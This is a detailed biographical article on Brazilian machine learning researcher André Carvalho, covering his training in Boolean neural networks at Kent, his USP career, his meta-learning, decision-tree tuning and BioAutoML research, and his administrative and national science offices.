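# André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho: career of a Brazilian machine learning researcher

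## Education, doctorate and rise to full professor

André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho is a Brazilian computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer learns a task from data instead of following rules written for it. He is a full professor at the Institute of Mathematical and Computer Sciences (ICMC) of the University of São Paulo (USP), in São Carlos, and has directed the institute since 2022. Readers outside Brazil are most likely to have seen his name in the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI systems such as the models behind chatbots. Brazil nominated him to the panel that reviewed the report's drafts, and his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *André C. P. L. F. de Carvalho*, lists the 2025 edition among his publications.

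### Computer science in Recife

Carvalho took his first degree, in computer science, at the Federal University of Pernambuco (UFPE) in Recife in 1987. In *Computer scientist diagnosed with autism seeks new connections with AI*, a first-person account published in April 2025 in Pesquisa FAPESP, the magazine of São Paulo's state research foundation, he recalled that students there still used punched cards and hardly anyone in Brazil knew of AI. He took one of the country's first AI courses and traces his interest in the field to it. He stayed at UFPE for a master's degree on neural networks for sequence recognition, which he finished in 1990.

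A neural network is a computing system inspired by the brain. Vasconcelos (1995), in *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks*, describes it as a large number of processing elements, or "neurons", each of which computes a simple mathematical function. Its power comes from the dense connections between them. In the most familiar kind, each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a single number. A network can be trained to recognise handwritten digits, for example, without anyone having to describe their shapes, by showing it many images labelled with the right answers and adjusting the weights a little each time until its own answers are right.

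UFPE could teach this material but had few people to supervise research in it. Carvalho told Pesquisa FAPESP that only two professors there worked on AI at the time, and that he, like many of his classmates, went abroad for his doctorate because the field was so young in Brazil. He also liked the idea of a small, quiet city. The Brazilian state was paying to train abroad the teachers its own departments lacked. Germano Vasconcelos, whose thesis supplied the definition above, wrote it at the University of Kent in England with money from CAPES, the Brazilian federal agency for postgraduate studies. He then returned to Recife as a lecturer in neural networks, according to UFPE's *Brief Biography* of what is evidently the same man.

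### The doctorate at Kent

Carvalho also chose Kent, where he received his doctorate in electronic engineering in 1994 for work on neural networks for image recognition. His published biographies give neither the thesis title nor a supervisor. The most likely supervisor is Michael Fairhurst, with David Bisset as second supervisor. Both co-wrote Carvalho's papers on the subject throughout these years, and Vasconcelos thanks them in those same roles, but co-authorship alone does not prove that they supervised Carvalho.

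*Integrated Boolean neural networks for feature extraction and image classification* (de Carvalho, Fairhurst and Bisset, 1992) lists the intended uses of the research as reading printed characters, inspecting industrial products automatically and processing medical images. Neural networks had often disappointed in practice because they took so long to train, according to *Goal seeking neural network architectures for image classification applications* (de Carvalho, Fairhurst and Bisset, 1992). The researchers' alternative was the Boolean neural network, which handles binary values, is easier to build in hardware and learns faster.

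A Boolean neuron of this type is a small table of memory cells, with no weights to adjust. The pattern of 0s and 1s on its inputs is the address of the cell to read, so a neuron with *N* inputs needs 2^*N* cells. The Kent group worked with a version called the goal seeking neuron, which Carvalho and his two co-authors described in full at an Argentine computer science congress in 1996 (de Carvalho, Fairhurst and Bisset, in *Implementation of Boolean Neural Networks on Parallel Computers*). Its distinctive feature is a third value, "undefined", which a cell can store and a neuron can pass on. All cells are undefined before training.

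A neuron with two inputs has four cells, at the addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11. If training presents the input 10 with the desired output 1, the neuron writes a 1 into cell 10. If it later receives a 1 on its first input and "undefined" on its second, addresses 10 and 11 both match, so it reads both cells and finds a 1 and an undefined value. During recall, the neuron outputs whichever of 0 and 1 occurs more often in the cells it reads, or "undefined" if they tie. Here it outputs 1, even though its second input is undefined.

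Learning needs only one pass through the training examples. Before learning each example, the network computes its current answer. In this phase, a neuron gives a definite value only when all the cells it consults agree on it. If the result is undefined, the network can learn either answer. If it is the opposite of the desired answer, that part of the network skips the example, so that new information never destroys old. When a neuron does learn, it uses a consulted cell that already holds the desired value if there is one, and otherwise fills an undefined cell. The address of the chosen cell determines the desired outputs of the neurons in the layer below. The drawback of this method is that an early example can block a later one that contradicts it.

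To save memory, the group arranged neurons in pyramids, in which each neuron passes its output to just one neuron in the next layer. A single neuron with 32 pixels as input would need 2^32 memory cells, more than four billion, while a pyramid of 31 two-input neurons covers the same pixels with 124. The pyramid can represent fewer distinctions than the single neuron, but de Carvalho and colleagues report that it generalises better to images outside the training set. A complete network consists of many such pyramids, each with its own selection of pixels as input.

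Carvalho and his co-authors cite a 1991 article by E. Filho, Fairhurst and Bisset as the source of this architecture. They also cite a 1987 master's dissertation from UFPE, by an E. Filho, on recognising signatures with Boolean networks. Recife and Canterbury were evidently linked by a research topic as well as by the people who travelled between them. *Classifying images using goal-seeking neural-network architectures* (de Carvalho, Fairhurst and Bisset, 1993) proposed adding a second Boolean network to extract useful features from an image before the pyramids classified it. *An Integrated Boolean Neural-Network for Pattern-Classification* (de Carvalho, Fairhurst and Bisset, 1994) joined the two parts and tested them on character recognition. The feature-extracting network, called SOFT, was self-organising, meaning that it formed its features from the images without being told the right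 answers.

The main result is in *Combining Boolean Neural Architectures for Image Recognition*, where De Carvalho, Fairhurst and Bisset (1997) found the combined network more effective at reading characters than the goal-seeking network alone. This supports the case for the front end, but the comparison is with the group's own earlier design. It does not show how Boolean networks compared with the weighted networks that Vasconcelos was studying in the same laboratory.

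In the 1996 paper, de Carvalho and colleagues tested speed, the original complaint. They used machine-printed characters taken from mail envelopes, each an array of 16 by 24 pixels, and a network of 144 pyramids. They spread the pyramids over up to 49 transputers, microprocessors made for linking together in parallel machines. Because pyramids work independently, each processor could take a batch of them and exchange few messages with the others. Training speed rose almost in proportion from two processors to four, then more slowly, and levelled off beyond 37 as communication offset the gains. With 432 pyramids, which meant more computing for each message, speed rose in proportion to the number of processors up to about 13. The researchers concluded that even a modest array cut training and classification times roughly tenfold.

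These results date from before hardware made it practical to train very large weighted networks, from which today's AI systems descend. Carvalho soon broadened his research, and dblp lists only one further paper by him and Fairhurst, a 1998 study of character recognition using another Boolean method.

### Up the ranks at USP

Carvalho returned to Brazil in 1993, a year before he completed the doctorate. He chose São Carlos for the quality of its universities and because it was not a big city. At first he had no post, only a grant from CNPq, the federal research council, but in 1994 the ICMC hired him as a professor. Consistent with that date, USP's repository lists *Feature extraction using the SOFT boolean architecture* (de Carvalho, Fairhurst and Bisset, 1994), a paper for the Brazilian neural networks symposium, under the ICMC. By 1996 he was giving his affiliation as the computer science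 department of the institute, then called the Institute of Mathematical Sciences of São Carlos.

An academic career at USP normally has three ranks, with an examination between the first and the second. The entry rank is *professor doutor* (grade MS-3), for holders of a doctorate. Candidates for a vacant post enter a public competition based on their record and tests, such as the one USP (2022) opened for a post in pharmacy. Carvalho does not specify his rank in 1994 in his own account, but he presumably started as a *professor doutor*, since he received his doctorate that year.

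The next step is the habilitation, or *livre-docência*. It too involves a public competition based on candidates' records and tests, but the successful candidate earns a title rather than a new job. USP's physics institute in São Carlos, for example, accepted applications throughout March 2024 under IFSC/USP's *Edital ATAc/IFSC-03/2024* (2024). Holders of the title can then advance to associate professor, the second rank, at grade MS-5. The time needed to obtain the habilitation varies. According to *Short Bio*, one mathematician took up his post on USP's Ribeirão Preto campus in 2013 and obtained his habilitation in 2020.

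Full professor (*professor titular*) is the top rank, at grade MS-6. An associate professor reaches it by competing for a post that the university has opened, not simply by serving long enough. When USP (2019) advertised one in construction engineering, it accepted applications for 180 days and offered a monthly salary of R$16,100.43.

Carvalho has been a full professor, the highest rank, since 2006, twelve years after he was hired, according to USP's *André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho*. His old staff page, *Professor André Ponce de Leon F. de Carvalho*, last edited in March 2009, lists "Habilitation -- USP" after his three degrees but gives no year. If he followed the usual order of steps, he received it between 1994 and 2006. His newer biographies omit the habilitation. They mention an associate professorship at the University of Guelph in Canada, but this was separate from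 his promotions at USP.

### The CNPq fellowship and the Lattes CV

The CNPq research productivity fellowship, like university rank, is a measure of a Brazilian academic's standing. It pays selected researchers a monthly sum on top of their salaries. Applicants submit a research project, and specialists in the field assess the project and the applicant's record, including publications and the training of students. An advisory committee of researchers from the discipline then ranks the applicants. Carvalho has sat on the committee for computer science. The fellowship runs for a fixed term, after which the holder must compete again.

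The scale used in Carvalho's biographies starts at level 2, followed by four steps within level 1, from 1D up to 1A. USP lists him at 1A, the top grade. Peers base the grade on a researcher's whole career, so it is a better indication of his standing among Brazilian computer scientists than a count of papers. It only ranks him relative to others in his field in Brazil, and does not certify any particular result.

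The grade and the year 2006 both come from his CV on Lattes, a national government platform where Brazilian researchers write and update their own CVs. Universities and funding bodies copy the CV summaries onto their own pages, where they can look like independent records. USP's profile of Carvalho is labelled as a translation from Lattes, and FAPESP's *André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho* lists the Lattes CV as its source. BrCris' *André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho*, an entry in a Brazilian research information system, repeats much of the USP text almost word for word, including the 2006 professorship and the 1A fellowship. All three pages may therefore rest on Carvalho's own account.

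Nothing suggests that he has misstated either fact. The summaries differ because people revise them and old copies stay online. The USP version lists him as a current member of the advisory council of a federal AI innovation network, while the English text on BrCris lists him as a former one. The newer version on FAPESP's page omits both the year of the professorship and the fellowship level, but this isn't evidence that he lost the fellowship. He can also be confused with another André de Carvalho at USP, a mathematician in the city of São Paulo. IME-USP's *André Salles de Carvalho* lists the mathematician's CNPq fellowship as level 1D, below a biography marked as supplied by its subject.

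An appointment notice in the official gazette would settle the 2006 date, but another copy of his CV would not. The evidence for the Kent period is better because publishers and libraries recorded his papers at the time. His two 1992 conference papers carry a Kent address, which matches his own chronology.

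## Research: choosing and tuning learning algorithms, and applying them

At Kent, Carvalho worked on one family of neural networks. Much of his later research concerns the more general problem of choosing a learning algorithm and its settings for a given dataset. A person or a program fixes these settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts, unlike the weights of a neural network, which training adjusts.

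### A small example

A decision tree classifies an example by applying a series of tests. A tree for identifying seeds might first test whether a seed is longer than five millimetres and then, depending on the result, test its width or its colour. Each path ends in a leaf, which holds the name of a species. The learning algorithm uses labelled training examples to pick the tests, but someone has to choose the hyperparameters, such as the maximum depth, which is the largest number of tests allowed on any path.

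An invented example uses 6,000 seeds from 11 equally common species. The algorithm builds a decision tree from 4,500 of them, and the other 1,500 are used to test how well the tree classifies new seeds. With a maximum depth of 3, the tree has at most 2^3 = 8 leaves, so it cannot identify all 11 species, and it misclassifies 630 of the test seeds (42%). With a maximum depth of 10, it misclassifies 240 (16%).

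A deeper tree can also be less accurate. Suppose a second dataset has only 150 patients, 100 for training and 50 held out, and the tree must classify each patient as ill or healthy. On the held-out patients, a tree of depth 3 makes 5 errors (10%) and a tree of depth 10 makes 8 (16%), because the deeper tree's extra tests fit chance patterns in the training data.

Trying two depths is easy. But an algorithm may have ten hyperparameters that affect one another, and each trial may take hours. Meta-learning saves trials by drawing on results from earlier datasets. Suppose these four, also invented, are on file:

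| Earlier dataset | Classes | Examples | Error at depth 3 | Error at depth 10 | Better depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2 | 150 | 10% | 16% | 3 |
| Wines | 3 | 300 | 12% | 17% | 3 |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 5,000 | 38% | 14% | 10 |
| Birdsong | 12 | 8,000 | 45% | 18% | 10 |

The seeds dataset, with 11 classes and 6,000 examples, is most similar to the digits and birdsong datasets. A tree depth of 10 worked best on both, so a simple meta-learning system would recommend that depth for the seeds dataset without training any trees on it, and the held-out errors support this choice.

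The numbers of classes and examples here are "meta-features", measurements that describe a whole dataset. Real systems use many more. According to *An experimental survey and Perspective View on Meta-Learning for Automated Algorithms Selection* (2025), these systems have tables with a row for every past experiment, listing the algorithm, its settings, the meta-features and the resulting performance. The method assumes that an algorithm with the same settings performs similarly on similar problems, so it offers little help with a dataset unlike any in the tables.

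Two of Carvalho's articles, both cited in *Dynamic Design of Machine Learning Pipelines via Metalearning* (2025), deal with support vector machines, another type of classifier. In 2012, he, Gomes, Prudêncio and others combined meta-learning with search techniques to select their settings. In 2019, he, Mantovani, Rossi and others predicted whether tuning would improve the classifier, which is useful because tuning takes computing time even when it doesn't help. Later papers listed in dblp deal with choosing meta-features, selecting algorithms for data that change over time, and designing neural networks.

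"Meta-learning" also means training a network on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Carvalho co-wrote the report on a 2021 competition in classifying images from a few examples, where adapting an existing network by ordinary further training worked better than meta-learning of this kind.

### "Better trees"

*Better trees* (Mantovani, Horváth, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) examines how often tuning is worthwhile for the two most widely used decision tree algorithms, CART and C4.5. It appeared in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery*, with Carvalho as the last of seven authors. The team started with 100 public datasets and dropped six whose tuning ran for more than 1,000 hours, which left 94.

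An earlier draft, *An empirical study on hyperparameter tuning of decision trees* (Mantovani, Cerri and colleagues, 2018), describes the experiments in detail. It compares each algorithm's default settings with six tuning methods. Random search tries settings at random. A genetic algorithm, particle swarm optimisation and an estimation of distribution algorithm each improve a small population of settings step by step. Sequential model-based optimisation builds a model of the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. Irace tests settings against each other and discards those that do significantly worse than a rival.

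Each method could test 900 settings. The researchers divided every dataset into ten parts and held out each part in turn. Tuning used only the other nine, which were divided again into three to score the candidate settings. The final test was fair because the held-out part played no role in choosing the settings. With 30 repetitions, each method went through 30 × 10 × 900 = 270,000 trials per dataset. The score was accuracy averaged over the classes, so that a tree could not do well by ignoring a rare class.

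The draft also covered CTree, an algorithm that uses statistical tests to decide when to split the data and that the 2024 article leaves out. On each dataset, Mantovani and colleagues compared the defaults with the best of the six methods:

| Algorithm | Tuning significantly better | Defaults significantly better | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 62 of 94 | 14 | 18 |
| C4.5 | 36 of 94 | 15 | 43 |
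| CTree | 23 of 94 | 38 | 33 |

*Better trees* reports the same pattern, with gains on most datasets for CART and on a third for C4.5. For C4.5, Mantovani and colleagues describe the typical difference in accuracy as small, with large gains on only a few datasets. The dataset counts somewhat overstate the benefit of tuning, because the comparison uses whichever method did best on each dataset, which a user would not know in advance.

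Irace had the best average rank among the tuning methods for all three algorithms, but only by a small margin. For CART, its advantage over random search, the simplest method, was not significant at the 5% level. Good settings also appeared early, mostly within the first 300 trials for CART and C4.5, and only a few hyperparameters made much difference. The minimum number of examples in a leaf mattered most, together with the minimum needed to attempt a split in CART. Someone with limited computing time could therefore tune those few hyperparameters with random search and keep most of the benefit.

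Tuning could make trees more accurate but harder to read, and people often choose decision trees because they can read them. The tuned CART trees were usually much larger than the default ones, while the tuned C4.5 trees were mostly smaller.

The draft also includes a small meta-learning analysis of when to tune C4.5. Mantovani and colleagues recommend tuning when a dataset has more than eight classes, when no single attribute separates the classes well, or when more than about 22% of the examples lie on the border between classes. The default settings do well when the attributes jointly separate the classes. These rules come from the same 94 datasets they describe, so they are hypotheses when applied to new datasets.

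The project began with a conference paper in Recife in 2016, eight years before the journal article. It belongs to the middle of Carvalho's career, when he and his students measured the effect of each choice separately. In his more recent projects, software makes the whole sequence of choices.

### BioAutoML

The clearest example is BioAutoML, a program for biologists who want to classify DNA, RNA or protein sequences but do not know machine learning. According to *BioAutoML*, Helmholtz's entry in a German research software directory, users need only a training set of sequences in FASTA files, the standard text format for such data. Robson Bonidia developed the program during a doctorate under Carvalho, who is also the last author of the main article, *BioAutoML* (Bonidia, Avila Santos and colleagues, 2022).

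Most learning algorithms need numbers, and a sequence is a string of letters. In the first of four steps, BioAutoML converts each sequence into numerical features. One family of features that the group developed uses Tsallis entropy, which measures how evenly the letters, or short strings of letters, occur:

S_q = (1 − Σ p_i^q) / (q − 1)

Here p_i is the share of the i-th letter or string, and q is a number the user can vary. With q = 2, a DNA sequence with equal shares of A, C, G and T scores 1 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.75. A sequence that is three-quarters A and one-quarter C scores 1 − (9/16 + 1/16) = 0.375, and a sequence of a single repeated letter scores 0. This score does not reflect the order of the letters, so the program computes many kinds of feature.

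The program's second step selects the useful features, and the third recommends a learning algorithm. The fourth tunes the algorithm's hyperparameters, which is the problem "Better trees" also addresses. This produces a trained model that can classify new sequences. The 2022 article applied the program to noncoding RNAs in bacteria, which have functions in the cell but do not carry instructions for making proteins. Bonidia's (2024) doctoral thesis, *BioAutoML*, reports robust results on these RNAs, anticancer peptides, and sequences from HIV and the virus that causes COVID-19.

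*How Usable is Automated Feature Engineering for Tabular Data?* (2025), a review of many automated feature-engineering programs, reports that BioAutoML has public code and documentation. But the reviewers could not install the 2023 version through Python's usual package system. After copying the code by hand, they could not run the main routine of its feature-engineering file and found no instructions that helped. Their difficulty counts against the claim that non-experts can use BioAutoML, though they did not test its accuracy on sequences because they wanted only the part that handles ordinary tables of data.

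The current version no longer needs to be installed. *BioAutoML-FAST* (2026) describes a free website on the ICMC's domain where users can analyse sequences without logging in. The site also stores 60 trained models for others to reuse and compare. In tests on independent datasets, it matched or outperformed leading methods, including ESM-2, a large neural network that learns its own features from protein sequences. Carvalho's group is also moving towards such networks. FAPESP's record of his largest listed grant, *IARA*, includes a doctoral scholarship on classifying and designing proteins with large language models.

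Jornal da USP (2026), the university's newspaper, reported in April that BioAutoML and a sister program, BioPrediction, were among the world's top 100 AI projects for sustainable development. The International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), a centre in Slovenia under the auspices of UNESCO, publishes the list and confirms that both are in the 2025 edition, although Orlic (2026) notified the BioPrediction team by email only on 11 February 2026. IRCAI rates BioAutoML "Outstanding" (*BioAutoML*, 2025) and BioPrediction, which predicts whether molecules such as proteins interact, "Promising" (*BioPrediction*, 2025). The project website AutoAI-Pandemics also states that BioAutoML is in IRCAI's top 10, but the IRCAI entry gives only the rating. The ratings reflect reviewers' opinions of submitted projects and do not replace testing the software.

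Carvalho's work extends beyond biology. By early 2025, dblp listed 168 journal articles and 220 conference papers by him. Many recent ones deal with Brazilian law and politics, including one on a system for finding legislative documents in the Chamber of Deputies and a study of similar amendments in the Senate. Others are about forecasting energy prices or helping to detect oral cancer in images.

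### IARA and the other funded centres

Carvalho also coordinates IARA, a research centre on AI for smart and sustainable cities, based at the ICMC. Its Portuguese name means "Artificial Intelligence Recreating Environments". The centre covers cybersecurity, education, infrastructure, environment and health. It has ten other principal investigators and branches at institutions in all regions of Brazil.

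FAPESP, the federal science ministry and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee fund IARA. In May 2021 they chose it as one of six new AI centres from 19 proposals, though they had planned to fund four. According to Agência FAPESP's *Six new artificial intelligence research centers announced in call issued by FAPESP* (2021), the three funders together would pay each centre R$1 million a year for up to ten years, and partner companies would match it, for a total of R$20 million. The grant did not start until August 2023, and FAPESP's *Artificial Intelligence in the Remaking of Urban Environments (IARA)* gives its end as July 2028. At the announced rate, IARA would receive R$10 million over those five years, half of it from companies, and would need a renewal to reach R$20 million.

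One product is a method for mapping where *Aedes aegypti*, a mosquito that spreads dengue, breeds in cities. Steffen Knoblauch and colleagues, including an IARA researcher but not Carvalho, published it in 2024. They used satellite and street-level images to detect likely breeding sites and estimate the number of immature mosquitoes. The study is among 21 publications that FAPESP links to the grant, in a list compiled automatically from papers' acknowledgements. The list also includes a paper on predicting football results, so the number of publications is a poor measure of what IARA has done for cities.

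The Embrapii unit at the ICMC serves industry more directly. Embrapii, a Brazilian organisation that shares the cost of companies' research projects, selected the institute as a data science unit. In TB Petroleum's *ICMC is selected to act as an Embrapii data science unit*, Carvalho said the unit would draw on the experience of CeMEAI, the institute's centre for industrial mathematics, which had worked with companies for 12 years. IARA was also to work with the unit.

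He also coordinates the National Institute of Science and Technology for AI for Social Good, part of a federal programme that funds research networks. His FAPESP profile lists this institute and the Embrapii unit without start dates, budgets or results. Of the three, only IARA has public records detailed enough to judge its scale and output.

### Detecting autism

Since 2023, Carvalho has been developing AI tools to make the diagnosis of autism earlier, more accurate and easier to obtain. He works with the psychiatrist Helena Paula Brentani and the computer scientists Fátima Nunes and Ariane Machado Lima, all at USP. Carvalho said in Pesquisa FAPESP that he was himself diagnosed with autism by a psychiatrist in 2020, when he was 54.

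The group is investigating four kinds of data: faces, brain signals, molecular markers and the movements of young children. Student projects attached to the IARA grant use two of these. One classifies autism symptoms from functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. It uses a graph neural network, which takes in points and the connections between them. In brain research, the points are usually brain regions, and two regions count as connected if their activity rises and falls together. A second project seeks to explain the output of such networks. A third applies transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, to children's movements.

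In April 2025, Carvalho said all this research was still in progress and gave no accuracy figures. He also stressed the need to distinguish autism from other conditions, such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A program that separates autistic children from children with no diagnosis may still fail in a clinic, where many children have some other condition.

### Books, theses and prizes

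Carvalho's best-known book is the Portuguese-language textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Machine Learning Approach*. According to his FAPESP profile, it won the Jabuti Prize, Brazil's leading book award, in 2012, and he has been a finalist three times. The profile does not name the category and, as with the 2006 professorship, the source is his own CV. The prize's list of winners would be better evidence. He also wrote *Automatic Design of Decision-Tree Induction Algorithms* (2015) with Rodrigo Barros and Alex Freitas, a short research book on using computers to design the algorithms that build decision trees.

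According to the same profile, he supervised three theses that won CAPES awards, two for the best thesis in computer science and one honourable mention. Four more were finalists in the Brazilian Computing Society's competition, and two of them won.

In 2025, a thesis he supervised won USP's prize for the best doctorate in the exact and earth sciences. It also won a human rights award from the University of Campinas and the Vladimir Herzog Institute. The profile does not name the thesis, but it may be Bonidia's *BioAutoML: Democratizing Machine Learning in Life Sciences*, defended on 31 January 2024. USP's 2024 prizes went to theses defended in 2023 (Jornal da USP, 2024), so the 2025 prizes would have covered those defended in 2024. Under the 2024 rules, the winner received R$10,000 and the supervisor R$5,000.

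## Directing the ICMC and other offices in Brazilian science

From 2018 onwards, Carvalho took on more offices in his institute, in USP's central administration and in the national bodies that fund and organise computer science, while continuing his research and supervision. In 2022 he became director of the ICMC, his most prominent office. He no longer holds the post, though some profiles still list him as director.

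### How the ICMC works

USP divides its teaching and research among units, each with its own director. Carvalho and Castelo Branco (2024) date the ICMC to 1971 in *Como a computação, a matemática e a estatística conectam a Universidade*, an article for the university's 90th anniversary. The institute's manual for new teachers (ICMC-USP, 2019) lists four departments: Mathematics, Computer Science, Applied Mathematics and Statistics, and Computer Systems. On 3 June 2026 the institute had 132 teaching staff and 103 technical and administrative staff, according to ICMC-USP's *Recursos Humanos* (2026).

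Carvalho defended this combination of subjects in a newspaper article he wrote as vice-director. IMPA, Brazil's national institute for pure and applied mathematics, reprinted it. He argued that people without a background in mathematics could meet the demand for workers in many branches of computing, but that data science is different, because someone who does not know how a technique works can only choose it by intuition or past experience. His example in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* is a program that predicts medical diagnoses, where a mistake can be fatal.

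The data for such a program form a matrix, with a row for each patient and a column for each clinical measurement. If there are far more columns than rows, a model can easily find patterns that exist only by chance. This is part of the "curse of dimensionality". Analytic geometry offers ways to reduce the number of columns. Statistics helps researchers plan data collection and judge whether a result is significant, and they need probability to build models that estimate how likely a diagnosis is. An institute with mathematicians, statisticians and computer scientists can teach all of this itself.

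To choose a director at USP, the unit holds an election, and the rector, who heads the university, then appoints the director by formal order. For example, the rector appointed Anna Helena Reali Costa director of the Escola Politécnica, the engineering school, for four years from 24 December 2025, and a separate order appointed the school's vice-director for the same term (USP, 2025).

A director manages the unit and signs its orders, but shares power with the departments, each of which has its own head, and with the Congregation, the unit's governing council. In the Department of Computer Systems, heads served two-year terms between September 2014 and September 2018, according to a management report by ICMC-USP, so a director could expect to work with more than one set of heads.

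### Vice-director and director

The manual of April 2019 lists Carvalho as vice-director under Maria Cristina Ferreira de Oliveira. His published CVs don't give dates for this post, but he probably held it from 2018 to 2022, given the institute's four-year cycle. One management report, by ICMC-USP (2014), dates from July 2014, and the next covers department heads up to September 2018. If directors changed at those points, Oliveira and Carvalho took office in 2018, and he succeeded her when their term ended. According to USP, he became director in 2022.

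The surviving paperwork from his term is mostly routine, but it shows some of what the job involved. On 12 February 2025, he sent the Department of Computer Science's academic plan to the Congregation for consideration. The plan (ICMC-USP, 2025) states that the department's mission is to train people in computing at undergraduate and postgraduate level, and that its goal is to match the best institutions in the world. It also lists providing a director of the institute, presumably Oliveira, among the department's contributions. The department drew up these goals, so they are poor evidence of Carvalho's own priorities.

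An institute order of 16 September 2025 set the terms on which former undergraduates could stand for election as alumni representatives on the Congregation, the institute's governing council. Candidates had to apply to the director using a form issued by ICMC-USP (2025). The alumni seats may be older than the order.

Carvalho's priorities are easier to see in the anniversary article he wrote with Kalinka Castelo Branco in April 2024. They describe efforts to improve mathematics teaching, bring robotics into schools, encourage girls to study the exact sciences and teach older people to use digital technology. They also commit the institute to continuing this work and to influencing innovation in public administration. Several of the programmes began before his directorship. The two students quoted in the article, one a 15-year-old at a summer school for girls, took part in 2021. On this evidence,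 his contribution to outreach was to keep existing programmes going.

Carvalho and Castelo Branco also argue in the article that the ICMC, as a pioneer of AI in Brazil, has a responsibility to train leaders who will promote ethical, fair and transparent use of AI models. They say the institute's research centres, including IARA, link it with companies and city governments.

### The end of the directorship

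Castelo Branco has since succeeded him and was in office by 10 August 2026, when she signed an ICMC order as director. Carvalho was still director on 7 March 2025, when Jornal da USP's *USP professor participates in international report on safety in artificial intelligence* (2025) described him as dean, its English word for director. A full four-year term that began in 2022 would have ended in 2026, and the earlier management reports suggest a mid-year change. The rector's order appointing Castelo Branco would give the exact date.

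His FAPESP profile still describes him as the "current Director", but this does not help to date the handover. The date on the page, 15 June 2026, refers to its statistics on grants and scholarships, while the biography comes from his Lattes CV and is undated.

### USP's office and centre for AI

The same profile lists him as coordinator of USP's Office for Digital Transformation and Artificial Intelligence, a newer post in the university's central administration. The office will set guidelines and coordinate action on the responsible use of digital technologies within the university, according to the 2026 Jornal da USP article *USP Office to define parameters for AI use in University routine*. Such guidelines might cover whether students may use a chatbot for an essay or which records staff may enter into one.

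Such questions don't fit USP's usual division of responsibilities, in which separate pro-rectors oversee undergraduate teaching, postgraduate teaching, research and innovation, culture and outreach, and inclusion. The rector made temporary appointments to all five posts, effective 25 January 2026, according to Diário Oficial do Estado de São Paulo's *Portarias do Reitor, de 26 de janeiro de 2026* (2026). A rule about chatbots in coursework concerns at least two of the pro-rectors, and a rule about research data concerns a third, so an office is needed to coordinate them.

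Carvalho probably became coordinator in late 2025 or in 2026. The post is missing from his June 2025 USP profile but appears in the text on FAPESP's site, which mentions prizes from 2025. That text also describes him as director of the ICMC, so he may have held both posts for a time, or he may equally have added the new post to his CV without removing the old one. The evidence for the appointment comes from his own CV. The founding act of the office or an order naming its coordinator would be stronger evidence.

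He is also vice-coordinator of USP's Center for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (CIAAM, from its Portuguese initials). The office deals with the university's own use of AI, while the centre brings together the people who research it. According to a USP document on its creation (2024), the centre's purposes include improving communication between research groups, offering them shared platforms and resources, transferring technology, and training people through seminars and courses. The wider aim is to keep USP in the lead nationally and strengthen its position abroad. The document compares CIAAM to other centres attached to the rector's office. CIAAM is therefore closer to the university's central management than IARA, which Carvalho runs from the ICMC with outside grants.

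His USP profile describes him as vice-director of CIAAM, apparently a different translation of the same title. It also lists him as director of the institute's centre for industrial mathematics, CeMEAI, and as vice-coordinator of the ICMC's MBA in data science. In Brazil an MBA is a specialisation course and does not lead to a master's degree.

He was also a member of the University Council, USP's highest governing body. Unit directors sit on the council, so his seat presumably came with the directorship and passed to Castelo Branco. He also joined USP's Budget and Heritage Committee for 2024 to 2026. "Heritage" (*patrimônio*) here means the university's property and other assets.

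### National offices in computer science

Carvalho was vice-president of the Brazilian Computer Society (SBC) from 2019 to 2023, which his FAPESP profile describes as two terms. BrCris gives the same years, but its text repeats his CV. An undated profile by the Federal University of Minas Gerais also lists him as vice-president. The national association holds conferences and runs the thesis competition in which two of his students won first prizes.

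Carvalho sat on CNPq's advisory committee for computer science from 2018 to 2021 and coordinated it from 2019 to 2020. The committee ranks applicants for the research productivity fellowship, so its members directly influence their colleagues' income and standing. Carvalho holds the fellowship himself.

USP reports that he returned to the committee for 2024 to 2027, but according to FAPESP's site he "served twice" as a member, which suggests that both periods are over. He may have left early, or the wording may be loose. The dates of the first period are the same in all his profiles.

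In 2019 he was vice-director of the ICMC, vice-president of the SBC and coordinator of the CNPq committee at the same time. He therefore helped manage a leading department, represent the profession and assess its researchers. From 2018 to 2020 he also sat on the technical and scientific council of the applied mathematics school at Fundação Getúlio Vargas, a private university and research institution. Such overlap is common in a field where senior academics do most of the reviewing, but it concentrates influence. It also makes the offices weaker as separate signs of esteem than their number suggests.

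Carvalho has also advised the federal government on AI policy. His USP profile lists him as a member of the governance group for the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA) at the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation. The ministry adopted the strategy in 2021 to guide public policy on areas such as AI research, education and regulation, and the group monitors how it is carried out. The profile gives no dates for his membership, and the newer profile on FAPESP's site does not mention it, so he may no longer be a member. Neither profile attributes a particular decision or proposal to him.

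He has also reviewed projects for many of Brazil's research funders, including the federal agencies CAPES and CNPq, the state foundations of São Paulo, Rio de Janeiro, Minas Gerais and Pernambuco, and the private Serrapilheira Institute.

### The Brazilian Academy of Sciences

Carvalho's FAPESP profile lists him as a full member of the Brazilian Academy of Sciences. The academy is a private non-profit association based in Rio de Janeiro that dates from 1916 and promotes science, technology, education and social welfare, according to its *Estatuto*. Only existing full members can nominate candidates for full membership, according to the academy's *About the Elections for the Academy*. Election therefore reflects the judgement of leading scientists from many fields, whereas the top CNPq grade reflects the opinion of other computer scientists.

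The year of his election is uncertain. Academia Brasileira de Ciências (2026) does not list him among the 18 new full members for its 2026 ceremony. The academy announced that group after its general assembly of 19 November 2025, according to *Ana Maria da Costa Ferreira elected a full member* (Wider, 2025). If his CV is right, he must have been elected earlier.

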